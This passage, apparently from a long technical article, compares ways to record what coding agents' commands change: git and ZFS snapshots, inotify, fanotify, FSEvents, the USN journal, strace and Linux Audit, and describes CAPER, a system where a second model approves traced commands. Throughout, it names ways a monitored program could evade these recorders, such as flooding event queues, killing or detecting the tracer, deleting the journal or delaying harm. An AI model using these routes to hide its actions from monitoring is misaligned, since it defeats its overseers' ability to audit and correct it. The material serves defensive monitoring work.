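Git finds these changes by looking at the files, so it detects them whether a shell command or a container made them. The untracked `scratch/` is recoverable because `add -A` stored it before the script ran. If the project's `.gitignore` listed `scratch/`, it would not have been stored, since the shadow repository follows the same rules. Adding `-f` includes ignored files, but the repository then also stores build output and `node_modules`.

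Git also skips any directory named `.git`, so a new hook in the project's own repository doesn't appear. Git doesn't store a file's owner, and the only permission it stores is whether the owner can execute the file. The snapshots therefore don't show when a command changes a file's owner or makes a private key readable by everyone. Effects 4 and 5 are also missing because they are outside the project.

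Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes an experimental shadow repository in the product's command-line version. It keeps a checkpoint for each turn of the conversation and lists individual tool calls under it. The examples show only the built-in write tool, and the page doesn't state whether a shell command gets its own checkpoint. Cline's shadow repository does include checkpoints for shell commands.

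Kiro's default restore keeps files created after the checkpoint, so `out.txt` would remain, while `--hard` deletes those files if the repository tracks them. Kiro deletes the repository when the session ends, so anyone who wants a lasting record has to copy the repository before then.

### Changes made by other programs

A difference between two snapshots includes changes to the dataset from any source, such as a save from the user's editor. *Survivor* (2019), a system for repairing services after an intrusion, compares two Btrfs snapshots and keeps only files that also appear in a log of writes by the affected service. Any write missing from the log is therefore also missing from the result.

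A dedicated dataset for each agent makes the filter unnecessary. On ZFS, a clone of a snapshot is a writable dataset that shares all unchanged blocks with the original:

```bash
zfs snapshot tank/project@base
zfs clone tank/project@base tank/agent1
zfs snapshot tank/agent1@before
```

If the agent works in `/tank/agent1` and no one else does, every difference between the snapshots comes from the agent or from a program acting for it, such as the container in effect 7. A second agent gets its own clone. The user has to merge the results into the project afterwards.

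*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that lets agents and users return to earlier states. The runtime puts the entire root filesystem of each agent's container on a dedicated ZFS dataset. Comparing snapshots of that dataset would also show the global package and the edited `~/.bashrc` (effects 4 and 5), provided the agent's home directory is inside the container.

### The cost of a snapshot after every tool call

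Two snapshots per session don't show which command made a change. A snapshot after every tool call narrows it down to one call, and ZFS is fast enough for this. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured 12 to 22 ms per snapshot in four write-heavy tests.

Crab restores an agent's sandbox after a crash, so it saves running processes as well as files. Saving the processes takes much longer than saving the files. On the same machine, 16 simultaneous process saves of 128 MB each took 1.3 seconds, and 64 saves of 1 GB each took 47 seconds. Dong and colleagues found a similar imbalance in two sandboxes based on virtual machines, where file operations accounted for at most 11% of the time to save or restore. A recorder that only lists changed files doesn't need to save processes, so it avoids the slower step.

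Crab also skips most snapshots. It passes the agent's requests to the model through a proxy, and each new request marks the end of the previous turn. An eBPF program in the kernel records which files the sandbox's processes have changed, and Crab takes a ZFS snapshot only if a change remains when the turn ends. More than 75% of turns left nothing to save, and Crab skipped the snapshot for up to 87% of turns.

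Command text would rarely have helped with this decision, because only 5.3% of the 12,483 shell commands in Wu and colleagues' recordings contained a redirection such as `> file`.

Most of the snapshot work happens while the agent is waiting for the model's next reply, which the proxy holds back until the snapshot is complete. With one crash per task, runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs without crashes or snapshots.

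Guo and colleagues report similar overhead for Planarian, which freezes the container while it saves processes and files so that a background process can't change a file between the two steps. Taking a snapshot after every tool call and rolling back once at the end added 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 build and configuration tasks. In a test with a remote database, the overhead was 3%. Both groups replayed recorded sessions, including the pauses for the model. A faster model would shorten those pauses, leaving less time to take snapshots without delaying the session.

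Adding an overlay layer for each tool call slows reads as the layers accumulate. Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TClone*, a system that duplicates live desktop sessions for agents. The first read of a 1 MB file from the lowest layer took about 1.3 ms with no added layers and 5.7 ms with 50. The increase was linear, so 15 layers, the most DeltaBox needed, would add about 1.3 ms. Reads of files already in the agent's own layer did not slow down.

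ZFS and Btrfs snapshots don't build up such a chain of lookups, but they can use more memory. Huang and colleagues note that if programs read the same file in two snapshots, Linux caches it twice even though the disk holds one copy.

### Changes that disappear between snapshots

Effect 3, the temporary file, is missing from all of these comparisons. `mktemp` usually puts such files in `/tmp`. If `/tmp` is on ZFS, `zfs diff` may list the directory itself as modified because its timestamp changed, but it can't show the file's name. On many Linux systems `/tmp` is held in memory, so disk snapshots don't cover it. Taking a snapshot after every tool call doesn't help, because the whole script runs in one call.

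Wu and colleagues deliberately leave out files created and deleted between checkpoints. Crab considers only the net change since the last checkpoint, because a restored sandbox doesn't need a file that no longer exists. An auditor might badly need that file, since an agent can download a script, run it and delete it in a single command. Crab's eBPF program records the creation and the deletion, but Crab discards both when it computes the net change. A recorder could keep these events.

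## Watching a workspace with inotify, fanotify, FSEvents and the USN journal

The kernel can notify another program when a file appears, changes or disappears, even if the file is short-lived like the one in effect 3. Linux provides these notifications through inotify and the newer fanotify, and macOS provides them through FSEvents. On Windows, the standard filesystem, NTFS, logs changes in the USN journal. Code editors, search indexes and backup programs rely on these systems.

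A notification identifies a file or directory and usually the kind of change, but it doesn't include the file's contents. In *Can FSEvents include Snapshots of the Changed Files?*, a post on Apple's developer forum, Barsky asked for a way to get the notification and the contents together and concluded that there seemed to be none. By the time a recorder opens the file, another command may have rewritten it. A notification feed therefore adds detail to a snapshot or an overlay but can't replace it as a source of old content.

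### inotify

A program that uses inotify creates a queue in the kernel, adds a watch for each directory of interest and reads events from the queue. According to the Linux manual page *inotify(7)*, an event contains the number of the watch, the type of change, the file's name within the directory and, for renames, a number called a cookie. The event doesn't include the full path, so the program has to keep its own table of which watch belongs to which directory. If the program watches `/tmp`, effect 3 produces events when the temporary file is created, modified and deleted, each with the file's name.

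An inotify watch on a directory doesn't cover its subdirectories. A project with 5,000 directories needs 5,000 watches, and Linux limits the number per user. New directories also create a race. Suppose npm creates `node_modules/demo` and immediately writes `package.json` inside it. By the time the listener reads the event for the new directory and adds a watch, the file may already be there, and the listener gets no event for it. The manual's remedy is to scan the directory right after adding the watch, but the scan can't find a file that npm created and deleted before the watch was added.

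inotify events don't identify the process or user behind a change, so the recorder can't even separate its own file accesses from other programs'.

A program can map a file to a region of memory and change it with ordinary memory operations, as some databases do. These writes produce no modification event. The listener may still get `IN_CLOSE_WRITE`, the event for closing a file that a program had opened for writing. Hashing the file after every such event catches many of these changes, but not those made by a program that keeps the file open past the end of the session.

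inotify also misses changes that another computer makes on a network filesystem, and writes to a file through a hard link outside the watched directory. It does report effect 7. The container writes `out.txt` through a different mount, but the watch belongs to the directory's inode, which both mounts share.

### The events for effect 1

The `inotifywait` command prints inotify events. Suppose it is watching the project directory when `sed -i` edits `app.conf`:

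```bash
$ inotifywait -m -e create,modify,close_write,move,delete /home/ana/project
/home/ana/project/ CREATE sedXq3T9a
/home/ana/project/ MODIFY sedXq3T9a
/home/ana/project/ CLOSE_WRITE,CLOSE sedXq3T9a
/home/ana/project/ MOVED_FROM sedXq3T9a
/home/ana/project/ MOVED_TO app.conf
```

The only file with a `MODIFY` event is `sedXq3T9a`, the temporary file. A listener that collects names only from `MODIFY` events would report a change to a file that no longer exists and omit `app.conf`.

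Watching `app.conf` directly doesn't solve the problem, because the watch is attached to the old inode. When the rename removes the last link to that inode, the listener gets a deletion event and then `IN_IGNORED`, meaning the kernel has dropped the watch. The listener would report `app.conf` as deleted and miss later edits.

A better listener treats `MOVED_TO` as a change to the destination. It matches the event to `MOVED_FROM` by their shared cookie, checks its list of existing files, and reports `app.conf` as modified if the name was already there or as created if not. The two events are usually consecutive, but other processes' events can come between them, and the second may arrive only with the next read. *inotify(7)* recommends waiting briefly for the second event. If a program moves a file out of the watched tree, there may be no second event.

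### fanotify

fanotify events include the number of the process that caused them. A listener can also place one mark on a whole mount or filesystem instead of thousands of watches on directories, which removes the race with new subdirectories. The original version was designed for uses such as virus scanning and had no events for creating, deleting or renaming files. The manual pages *fanotify(7)*, *fanotify_init(2)* and *fanotify_mark(2)* give the kernel version of each addition:

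| Linux version | Addition |
|---|---|
| 2.6.37 | Open, read, modify and close events; marks on files, directories and mounts |
| 4.20 | Marks on a whole filesystem |
| 5.0 | An event for opening a program to execute it |
| 5.1 | File handles; create, delete, move and metadata events |
| 5.9 | Names of directory entries |
| 5.13 | Limited use without root privileges |
| 5.15 | Process file descriptors |
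| 5.17 | A single rename event with the old and new names |

Kernel developers have also added some of these features to later releases of Linux 5.10 and 5.15.

In fanotify's original mode, each event comes with an open descriptor for the file, and the listener looks up the descriptor's current path. For effect 1, the listener finds `sedXq3T9a` if it looks before the rename and `app.conf` if it looks after. In the newer mode, an event contains the entry's name and a file handle that identifies the parent directory even if the directory's path changes. With `FAN_RENAME`, the listener gets both names for effect 1 in one event, so it has no cookies to match.

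A fanotify mark on a mount can't report creations, deletions or renames, and it covers only accesses through that mount. The container in effect 7 reaches the project through a second mount, so a mark on the host's mount misses the write, while a mark on the filesystem includes it. On Btrfs, however, marking a subvolume can fail with `EXDEV`, and the recorder then has to use another method.

Marking a mount or a filesystem with fanotify requires the `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` capability, which usually means running the recorder as root. Since Linux 5.13, ordinary users can mark individual files and directories, but the kernel hides the ID of the process that caused an event unless that process is the listener. Without root, fanotify has little advantage over inotify for this purpose.

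Even with root, a process number may not be enough to identify a command. `sed` runs for a few milliseconds and has often exited before the listener reads the event, so its details are no longer available. Linux may also later give its number to another process. A process file descriptor avoids that confusion because it refers to one particular process, but the kernel creates it only when the listener reads the event, and the listener gets an error value if the process has already exited.

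The execution event added in Linux 5.0 helps identify which program changed a file. If process 4312 opens `/usr/bin/sed` to execute it and then renames a file, the recorder can attribute the rename to `sed`. The event doesn't include the arguments or show whether the agent or the user started the process.

fanotify has the same gap for memory-mapped writes as inotify. It may also merge consecutive events for one file from one process, so a single event can show that `date` modified a file and closed it without showing how many writes there were.

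### FSEvents

On macOS, a background service collects notifications from the kernel, passes them to listeners and stores them in a database on disk. Apple's *Technology Overview* describes events that identify the directory where something changed, but not what changed. The service also combines events that occur close together, so the first two effects could appear as a single event for `/Users/ana/project`. The listener would then have to compare the directory with a stored list of its files to identify them. Later versions of macOS can also report changes to individual files, although the service may combine several changes to a file into one event.

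Events are numbered in increasing order. A recorder can save the current number before a session, do nothing while the agent works, and then request all events after that number. This works even if the computer restarts in between.

Apple's *Using the File System Events API* documents several flags that mean the listener must check the disk again. `MustScanSubDirs` means that the service has merged events from a directory and its subdirectories, so the listener must scan everything below the given path. `KernelDropped` and `UserDropped` mean that events have been lost and the listener must scan every directory it monitors. `RootChanged` means that someone has moved, renamed or deleted the monitored directory or moved one of its parents. The macOS file watcher in the Clang compiler's source code treats the event stream as invalid after any of the first three flags.

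Unlike Endpoint Security, Apple's interface for security products, FSEvents doesn't identify the process that made a change. But Kevin Elliott, an Apple support engineer, points out in *FSEvents vs Endpoint Security Framework for a macOS file-operation audit product* that FSEvents detects memory-mapped writes that Endpoint Security misses, because FSEvents tracks changes on the disk rather than system calls. The developer he was answering also reported frequent `MustScanSubDirs` events from FSEvents on external drives when nothing along the path had changed.

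### The USN journal

NTFS adds a record to its journal whenever a file or directory changes, whether or not any program is listening. According to Microsoft's *USN_RECORD_V2 structure (winioctl.h)*, a record contains:

- an update sequence number (USN), which gives its position in the journal
- a reference number for the file and another for its parent directory
- the file's name and attributes
- the time
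- a set of reason flags, such as `FILE_CREATE`, `DATA_OVERWRITE`, `FILE_DELETE` and `SECURITY_CHANGE`.

A USN journal record doesn't identify the process that made the change, so Windows users who need that have to add ETW, the system's event-tracing facility. The record also lacks the file's full path, which the recorder has to rebuild from parent file reference numbers.

NTFS accumulates a file's reason flags until the file closes. Microsoft's *Change Journal Records* gives the example of a program that writes to a file, sets its timestamp, writes again, truncates it, writes a third time and closes it. NTFS adds a record for the first write, the timestamp change, the truncation and the close, but not for the second and third writes, because the flag for overwritten data is already set.

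A rename produces two records, one with the old name and one with the new. Both have the same file reference number, so a recorder can follow a temporary file to its final name.

To record a session, an administrator can note the journal's identifier and next USN beforehand and read from that position afterwards:

```
fsutil usn queryjournal C:
fsutil usn readjournal C: startusn=0x1a2b3c00
```

The journal has a maximum size, and NTFS discards the oldest records when it is full. The recorder must therefore check that the first USN still in the journal is no higher than its saved position. Microsoft's *Creating, Modifying, and Deleting a Change Journal* states that administrators can delete and recreate the journal, and an agent with administrator rights could do the same. The recorder must therefore also compare the journal's identifier with the saved one.

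The USN journal records changes made by every program on the volume during the session. It can't be used to undo those changes because it leaves out the changed data to save space, as Microsoft's *Keeping an Eye on Your NTFS Drives* explains.

### Queue overflow

inotify and fanotify keep events in memory until the listener reads them. If events arrive faster than the listener reads, the queue eventually reaches its limit and the kernel drops further events. It then adds an overflow event, `IN_Q_OVERFLOW` or `FAN_Q_OVERFLOW`, which shows that something is missing but not what.

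fanotify's queue limit was fixed at 16,384 events before Linux 5.13. Administrators can now change it in `/proc/sys/fs/fanotify/max_queued_events`, and inotify has a similar setting.

A large dependency install can plausibly reach this limit. In the `try` benchmarks by Lamprou and colleagues, a test program created roughly 2,100 small files per second, not counting the time to leave the namespace. If the listener receives separate events for creating, modifying and closing each file, that makes about 6,400 events per second. A listener that stopped reading would lose events after about 2.6 seconds.

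If the listener hashes files as it goes and handles 4,000 events per second, the queue grows by about 2,400 events per second and fills in seven seconds. An install of 10,000 files would finish before then, but one of 20,000 files would overflow the queue and lose roughly 6,000 events. A real install may be slower than the test program because it also has to download and unpack packages, and merged events would reduce the load further.

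The same thing happens on macOS. A GitHub bug report about a file-watching library describes how a huge number of simultaneous changes in a directory and a slow listener led to an event with both `UserDropped` and `MustScanSubDirs` set. One older release of Apple's kernel allowed only 4,096 file events by default.

The listener can lower the risk by copying events straight to a log and doing the hashing in another thread. A privileged fanotify listener can also remove the queue limit with `FAN_UNLIMITED_QUEUE`, but the queue may then use a lot of memory.

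### Recovering after an overflow

Recovery requires a list of the files and their hashes from before the session. The recorder should add permissions and owners, since a hash doesn't change with them, and update an entry whenever it processes an event for that file. The sign of lost events determines how much it has to scan again:

| Feed | Sign | What to scan |
|---|---|---|
| inotify | `IN_Q_OVERFLOW` | Every watched directory tree |
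| fanotify | `FAN_Q_OVERFLOW` | Everything under the marks |
| FSEvents | `KernelDropped` or `UserDropped` | Every monitored directory tree |
| FSEvents | `MustScanSubDirs` only | The given directory and everything below it |
| USN journal | New identifier, or saved position no longer in the journal | Every directory the record should cover |

For inotify or fanotify, the procedure is:

1. Mark the record as incomplete from the last moment when the queue was known to be empty. The events have no timestamps, so the time of the overflow event itself would be too late.
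2. Keep the feed running during the scan, or start a new one first, so that it reports any further changes.
3. Walk the directories, add any missing inotify watches, and compare each file with the stored list.
4. Log each difference as a change found by scanning, with no process and no exact time.
5. Update the list and end the incomplete interval when the scan finishes. If the queue overflows again in the meantime, repeat the scan.

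The recovery scan opens and reads thousands of files. An inotify listener should not subscribe to open and read events, because the scan could then cause another overflow. A fanotify listener can recognise its own accesses by their process ID.

A scan can't find a file that a program created and deleted during the gap. A program could exploit this by flooding the queue just before it uses a temporary file. Elliott guesses that normal use of a Mac involves 100 to 1,000 open calls per second and that an attacking process could easily make more than 10,000. At 10,000 calls per second and one event per call, a queue of 16,384 events would fill in about 1.6 seconds if the listener had stalled. The temporary file would be missing from the record, but the overflow event would still show that the record has a gap.

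## Tracing a command's system calls with ptrace and strace

ptrace is the Linux interface that debuggers use to control other programs. A recorder that uses it can't lose events to a full queue, because each traced process waits until the recorder has dealt with its latest system call. The `strace` command, which is built on ptrace, prints each system call with its arguments and result. The output shows which process made each change, and it covers new processes and network connections as well as files. Tracing slows commands down and makes a few behave differently, including one in the test script.

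### How ptrace works

The Linux manual page *ptrace(2)* calls the observing process the tracer and the observed one the tracee. Each thread of a program is a separate tracee. To record one `openat` call by `sed`, the two go through these steps:

1. The tracer starts a child process, which calls ptrace with `PTRACE_TRACEME` and then loads the command. A tracer can also attach to a running process with `PTRACE_SEIZE`.
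2. The tracer resumes the tracee with `PTRACE_SYSCALL`. The tracee runs normally until it makes a system call. The kernel then stops it before carrying out the call and notifies the tracer.
3. The tracer reads the call's number and arguments. The path argument of `openat` is only a memory address, so the tracer has to copy the text from the tracee's memory.
4. The tracer uses `PTRACE_SYSCALL` again. The kernel carries out the call and stops the tracee a second time.
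5. The tracer reads the result, here a file descriptor or an error code, and resumes the tracee.

The options `PTRACE_O_TRACEFORK`, `PTRACE_O_TRACEVFORK` and `PTRACE_O_TRACECLONE` make the kernel attach the tracer to every new child process and thread. Each one starts stopped and inherits the options, so it can't do anything before tracing begins. inotify, by contrast, can miss changes made in a new directory before a watch is added to it.

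If the tracer dies, the kernel normally detaches the tracees and lets them continue unobserved. An agent's commands usually run as the same user as the tracer, so one of them could kill it. With `PTRACE_O_EXITKILL` set, the kernel instead kills the tracees when the tracer exits.

A hostile program can also falsify a path in the log. After the tracer copies the path in step 3, another thread can change it in memory before the kernel reads it. If the call opens a file, the tracer can check the path by looking up the returned descriptor.

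### Why some commands slow down more than others

An ordinary system call enters the kernel and returns to the same process. Under ptrace, the tracee stops twice per call, and each stop involves a context switch to the tracer and another one back. Each call therefore requires four context switches, plus the system calls that the tracer makes to read the arguments and resume the tracee.

The added time is therefore about 2 × *N* × *c*, where *N* is the number of system calls and *c* is the time per stop. If a stop took 5 microseconds, for example, a compute-heavy program that makes 1,000 calls during one second of work would take 10 ms longer, or 1%. A file-heavy program that makes 100,000 calls in the same time would take one second longer, doubling its running time.

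A recorder can ignore many of those calls. Seccomp, a Linux feature used mainly in sandboxes, lets a process install a small filter that the kernel runs on every system call. The filter can allow a call, refuse it or pass it to the tracer. A tracer can use the filter to let unneeded calls through at nearly full speed, but the process still stops twice for each selected call. If 10% of the file-heavy program's calls are selected, the added time falls from one second to 0.1 seconds. The saving is smaller for a program that mostly opens, checks and deletes files, because the recorder needs those calls. The filter also can't select calls by path, because it receives the address of the path but not the text.

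Measurements from agent commands suggest that tracing adds a modest delay. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed `strace` in CAPER, their system for approving agents' shell commands. (They are a different group from the one that built Crab.) Tracing added 14 ms to a command at the median and 25 ms at the 95th percentile. The median traced command took 81 ms in total.

Lamprou and colleagues ran two of their benchmark groups for `try` with tracing and a seccomp filter turned on. Compiling several C files took 1.0 times as long as a normal run, and a set of language-processing scripts took 1.2 times as long. Short file commands slowed down much more. All these measurements include the overlay's fixed set-up time, so they don't isolate the slowdown from tracing. They observed that this slowdown grows with the number of effects and was most noticeable in programs written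 in interpreted languages, which open many library files before they start work.

### A strace command for agent sessions

The following command traces the whole test script:

```bash
strace -f --seccomp-bpf -yy -ttt -s 200 -o /var/tmp/trace.log \
  -e trace=%file,%process,%network,write,ftruncate,fchmod,fchown \
  bash setup.sh
```

The manual page *strace(1)* documents the options:

| Option | Effect |
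|---|---|
| `-f` | Follows child processes and threads |
| `--seccomp-bpf` | Stops processes only for the selected calls |
| `-yy` | Prints the path or network address behind each file descriptor |
| `-ttt` | Starts each line with the time in seconds since 1970, to the microsecond |
| `-s 200` | Prints up to 200 bytes of a string instead of 32 (file names always appear in full) |
| `-o` | Writes the trace to a file instead of mixing it with the command's error messages |
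| `-e trace=` | Selects the calls to record |

In the last option, `%file` covers every call that takes a file name, `%process` covers starting and ending processes, and `%network` covers network calls. The other four calls change a file through an open descriptor. The list isn't complete, because a program can write with `pwrite64` or `writev` instead of `write`.

`--seccomp-bpf` works only with `-f` and doesn't work on processes that were already running. If `strace` can't install the filter, it stops the processes at every system call, so the trace is still usable but the command runs more slowly.

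`strace` exits with the same status as the command, so a harness can put it in front of each shell call without changing the exit code. But if the agent starts a development server in the background, `strace` keeps running until the server exits, and the tool call appears to hang. Interrupting `strace` then kills the server, because `--seccomp-bpf` also turns on `PTRACE_O_EXITKILL`. Adding `-DDD` avoids both problems by running the tracer in a separate session, where it can keep recording the server after the tool call returns.

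### The trace of effect 1

Here is a shortened trace of the `sed` command, without the times:

```
4312 execve("/usr/bin/sed", ["sed", "-i", "s/debug=false/debug=true/", "app.conf"], ...) = 0
4312 openat(AT_FDCWD</home/ana/project>, "app.conf", O_RDONLY) = 3</home/ana/project/app.conf>
4312 openat(AT_FDCWD</home/ana/project>, "./sedXq3T9a", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0600) = 4</home/ana/project/sedXq3T9a>
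4312 write(4</home/ana/project/sedXq3T9a>, "debug=true\n", 11) = 11
4312 fchmod(4</home/ana/project/sedXq3T9a>, 0100644) = 0
4312 rename("./sedXq3T9a", "app.conf") = 0
4312 exit_group(0) = ?
```

The first line shows process 4312 loading `sed` with its full list of arguments, which fanotify doesn't provide. In the second line, `sed` opens `app.conf` for reading and receives descriptor 3. `AT_FDCWD` means the path is relative to the working directory, which `-yy` prints beside it.

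Next, `sed` creates the temporary file. `O_CREAT|O_EXCL` makes the call fail if the name already exists, and `0600` limits access to the owner. `sed` then writes the changed line and gives the new file the old file's permissions. The `rename` call replaces `app.conf` with the new file. As with inotify, a recorder has to treat the rename as the change to `app.conf`.

The paths in the `rename` line are relative, and `strace` doesn't print the working directory there, so the recorder has to track each process's working directory from earlier lines, including any `chdir` calls.

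The complete trace is far longer, because `sed` also loads its shared libraries and language settings. In CAPER's tests, the median trace was 62.5 KB per command.

### What the trace lacks

The trace shows that `sed` replaced `app.conf` but doesn't include the old contents. `strace` can log all the data that programs read or write through chosen descriptors. For effect 1, the log would include the old text, because `sed` reads the whole file. It wouldn't help with effect 2, because `rm` deletes files without reading them.

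Like inotify, `strace` misses writes through a memory mapping. But the program must first open the file for both reading and writing, and the trace includes that call. A recorder can therefore treat every `O_RDWR` open as a possible change and compare the file with an earlier copy. Programs can also submit file operations through io_uring, a queue in memory shared with the kernel. `strace` may then show the calls that set up and submit the queue but not the individual operations.

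The trace also omits work done outside the traced process tree. The last sign of effect 7 in the trace is the Docker client's request to the daemon's socket, usually `/var/run/docker.sock`. A program can also deliberately keep a child process out of the trace by starting it with the `CLONE_UNTRACED` flag.

A process can have only one tracer. If the agent runs a debugger on a program inside the traced session, the debugger fails because `strace` is already attached. LeakSanitizer, which finds memory leaks in C and C++ programs, fails for the same reason because it also uses ptrace. A test suite that passes normally can therefore fail under `strace`, and the agent might try to fix a bug that doesn't exist. `strace` also can't attach to a program that another tracer already controls.

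With `--seccomp-bpf`, strace can miss calls that another seccomp filter blocks. For example, if the harness's sandbox has a filter that makes every `connect` call fail, that failure takes precedence over notifying strace, so the attempted connection never appears in the log.

Set-user-ID programs cause the most serious problem for the test script. They run with the privileges of the file's owner, not the user who started them, and set-group-ID programs do the same with the file's group. `sudo` is one example, and `crontab` is usually another because ordinary users can't write to the schedule directory. When an ordinary user traces these programs with `strace`, they start without the extra privileges. Effect 8 would then probably fail with a permission error, even though the script works without tracing.

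When `strace` runs as root with `-u ana`, the command runs as user `ana` and set-user-ID programs still gain their usual privileges. The recorder may then have to do without `--seccomp-bpf`, because an ordinary user's process can install a seccomp filter only after it permanently gives up the ability to gain privileges by starting another program.

### How try uses tracing

`try` has an optional tracing mode that also shows the files a command read. It uses `strace` with a seccomp filter to trace only calls that take a path, such as `open`, `mkdir` and `unlink`. A program usually has to open a file before it can read, write or map it, so the `open` call identifies the file and the kind of access requested. `try` counts an open with `O_RDONLY` as a read and any other open as a read and a write. Tracing only calls that take a path avoids stopping at every `read` and `write`, but the log can't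 show whether a program wrote to a file it opened for writing. Users can add more calls to the filter to record that detail.

`try` also records failed lookups, because a missing file can affect what a command does. Suppose a compiler looks for `config.h` in the project's `include` directory, doesn't find it, and uses a copy in `/usr/include`. If someone later adds `include/config.h`, the same command will produce a different program, although none of the files it first read have changed. Lamprou and colleagues call the failed lookup a negative dependency. Recording these lookups can help explain why an agent's command behaved differently in two sessions. `strace` includes failed calls by default, and its `-z` option omits them.

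In one test, the researchers traced 1,562 runs of `ls`, `cp`, `rm`, `sed` and `xargs` with different arguments to work out the order in which each command reads and writes. They compared the results with descriptions that other researchers had written by hand for PaSh, a system that runs parts of shell scripts in parallel. The results matched or extended those descriptions, and in three cases the traces revealed effects that the descriptions omitted. This is good evidence that path-based tracing works for ordinary utilities, but the test didn't include programs designed to hide their effects.

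### How CAPER uses tracing to approve commands

CAPER runs each command in a sandbox and uses another language model to decide whether to keep the result, whereas `try` leaves that review to a person.

Every task has its own Docker container with networking disabled. CAPER snapshots the container, runs the command once under `strace -f`, and withholds the output from the agent. A separate language model, the approver, then receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and a short report of its effects. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

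CAPER has to shorten the trace before the approver sees it. When a container starts, CAPER records the files that the shell, the program loader and the tracer open on their own, and it subtracts these from each trace. The report keeps changes to files, attempted connections, printed output, and reads of sensitive files such as private keys. The target size is 4 KB, and the limit is 8 KB. If CAPER has to omit events, the report includes the number omitted.

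CAPER also guesses where outgoing data came from, based on the order of events. If a process reads `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and then prints text or tries to open a connection, the report lists `.env` as a possible source. The trace doesn't show whether the program used what it had read, and CAPER doesn't make the link if one process reads the secret and another sends it.

In one example, the agent ran a project script called `check-deps.py`. The trace was 165 KB. The 3.4 KB report showed that the script had read `.env`, printed 165 bytes and tried to connect to three addresses on port 53, which programs use to look up domain names. The approver blocked the command because a dependency check has no reason to do this. With networking disabled, however, a program that needs to look up a server's name fails before it tries to contact the server, so the report may not contain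 the real destination.

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks based on Zhong and colleagues' tests of tools that also delete or overwrite an unrelated file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so an approver that blocks the twin has made a mistake.

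| Approval method | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | Not applicable |
| CAPER's approver without the report | Not tested | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fourth row shows the main benefit of observing effects. Without the report, the approver prevented much of the harm, but only by blocking most of the harmless tools too. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it refers to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. These included every compiled program, because the model couldn't read compiled code.

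The comparison with YoloFS suggests that the choice of judge also matters. YoloFS leaves the agent to undo any damage. The agent reverted something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm.

The experiments don't show how much of CAPER's success comes from `strace`. CAPER finds lasting file changes by comparing the workspace before and after the command, not from the trace. All the harm in YoloFS-Ext consists of deleted or overwritten files, which that comparison can detect by itself. Removing the before-and-after text from the report raised harm from 7.8% to 13.7%, and all of the increase came from overwritten files. The trace should matter more for stolen data. On SABER's information-leak tasks, harm fell from 27.2% without approval to 4.3% with CAPER, but the experiments didn't include a version without tracing.

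CAPER's caution also lowered the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% when nothing checked its commands to 48.6%. Each system attempted each task only once. The researchers also revised SABER's scoring rules after finding false positives, though CAPER had the lowest rate of harm under the original rules too (9.0%, compared with 16.0% for the next-best existing system).

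Tracing is a small part of the delay. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command, mostly for the snapshot, and about 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide.

A program could defeat CAPER by doing nothing harmful during the traced run. It could detect the tracer, wait until a later date or spread the harm over several harmless-looking commands. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark includes such an attacker.

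### Lessons from packaging tools and build systems

Programmers traced file use long before coding agents existed. CDE and ReproZip package a program so that it can run on another computer, and both use ptrace to find the files that a sample run opens. CDE copies these files into a directory and later uses ptrace again to redirect the program to the copies. ReproZip stores the list in a database and lets the user edit it before packing. Either package will lack files that the program needs only for other inputs, unless the user adds them or traces another run. Similarly, an approved run in CAPER doesn't prove that the same tool will be safe next time.

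Build systems such as Riker and Rattle trace commands to learn which steps to repeat after a file changes. Riker uses ptrace with a seccomp filter. It also loads a small library into each process to handle some frequent calls without a context switch, which reduces the number of stops. Rattle relies entirely on such a library, which intercepts calls to the standard C library. This method is fast, but it doesn't detect file accesses by statically linked programs, which include their own copy of the C library code, or by programs that call the kernel directly. Many Go programs are in one of these groups, so a recorder for agents that used only library interception would miss a lot.

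On Linux, Tup runs commands inside a special filesystem that reports each file access, so it works regardless of how a program was compiled. By default it ignores files outside the project, which would exclude effects 4 and 5. On Windows, Microsoft's build system BuildXL intercepts calls to the system's programming interface from inside each process. On Linux, it has used a preloaded library for most programs and ptrace for statically linked ones, which limits ptrace's slowdown to the programs that the library can't observe.

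Two research systems build on `try` in the same way. hS runs the steps of a shell script out of order and discards the results of any step that depends on an unfinished one. Incr reruns only the steps that a change affects. Lamprou and colleagues report that hS runs scripts up to 9.3 times faster and Incr up to 373.3 times faster. Such systems need a more complete list of reads than an undo feature does, because a single missed read can make them reuse an outdated result.

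## Recording agent activity with the Linux Audit subsystem

Linux Audit, a kernel feature since about 2004, logs system calls without a tracer that stops each process. Administrators mainly use it to investigate break-ins and comply with security regulations. Setting it up requires root, but the agent doesn't need root and its commands run normally. Debuggers work, and effect 8 succeeds because `crontab` works too.

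### The path of an event

When a process makes a system call, the kernel records the time, the call's number and its first four arguments. As it carries out the call, it also records each path it looks up and the inode it finds there. Just before the call returns, the kernel compares these details with a list of rules. It has the call's result by then, so a rule can, for example, be limited to calls that failed.

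If a rule matches, the kernel adds one or more records to an in-memory queue called the backlog. The auditd daemon reads the queue and appends the records to `/var/log/audit/audit.log`.

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) treats all system-call tracing, not only `strace`, as open to a race in which a program changes a path after the recorder has read it. Audit's path records appear to be an exception, because the kernel logs the same copy of the path that it uses for the call. The kernel source file *auditsc.c* implements this.

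### Rules for a coding agent

Suppose the agent has its own user account, `agent`, with permission to edit the project in `/home/ana/project`. This rule file covers program execution, file changes and outbound connections:

```
-b 8192
-f 1
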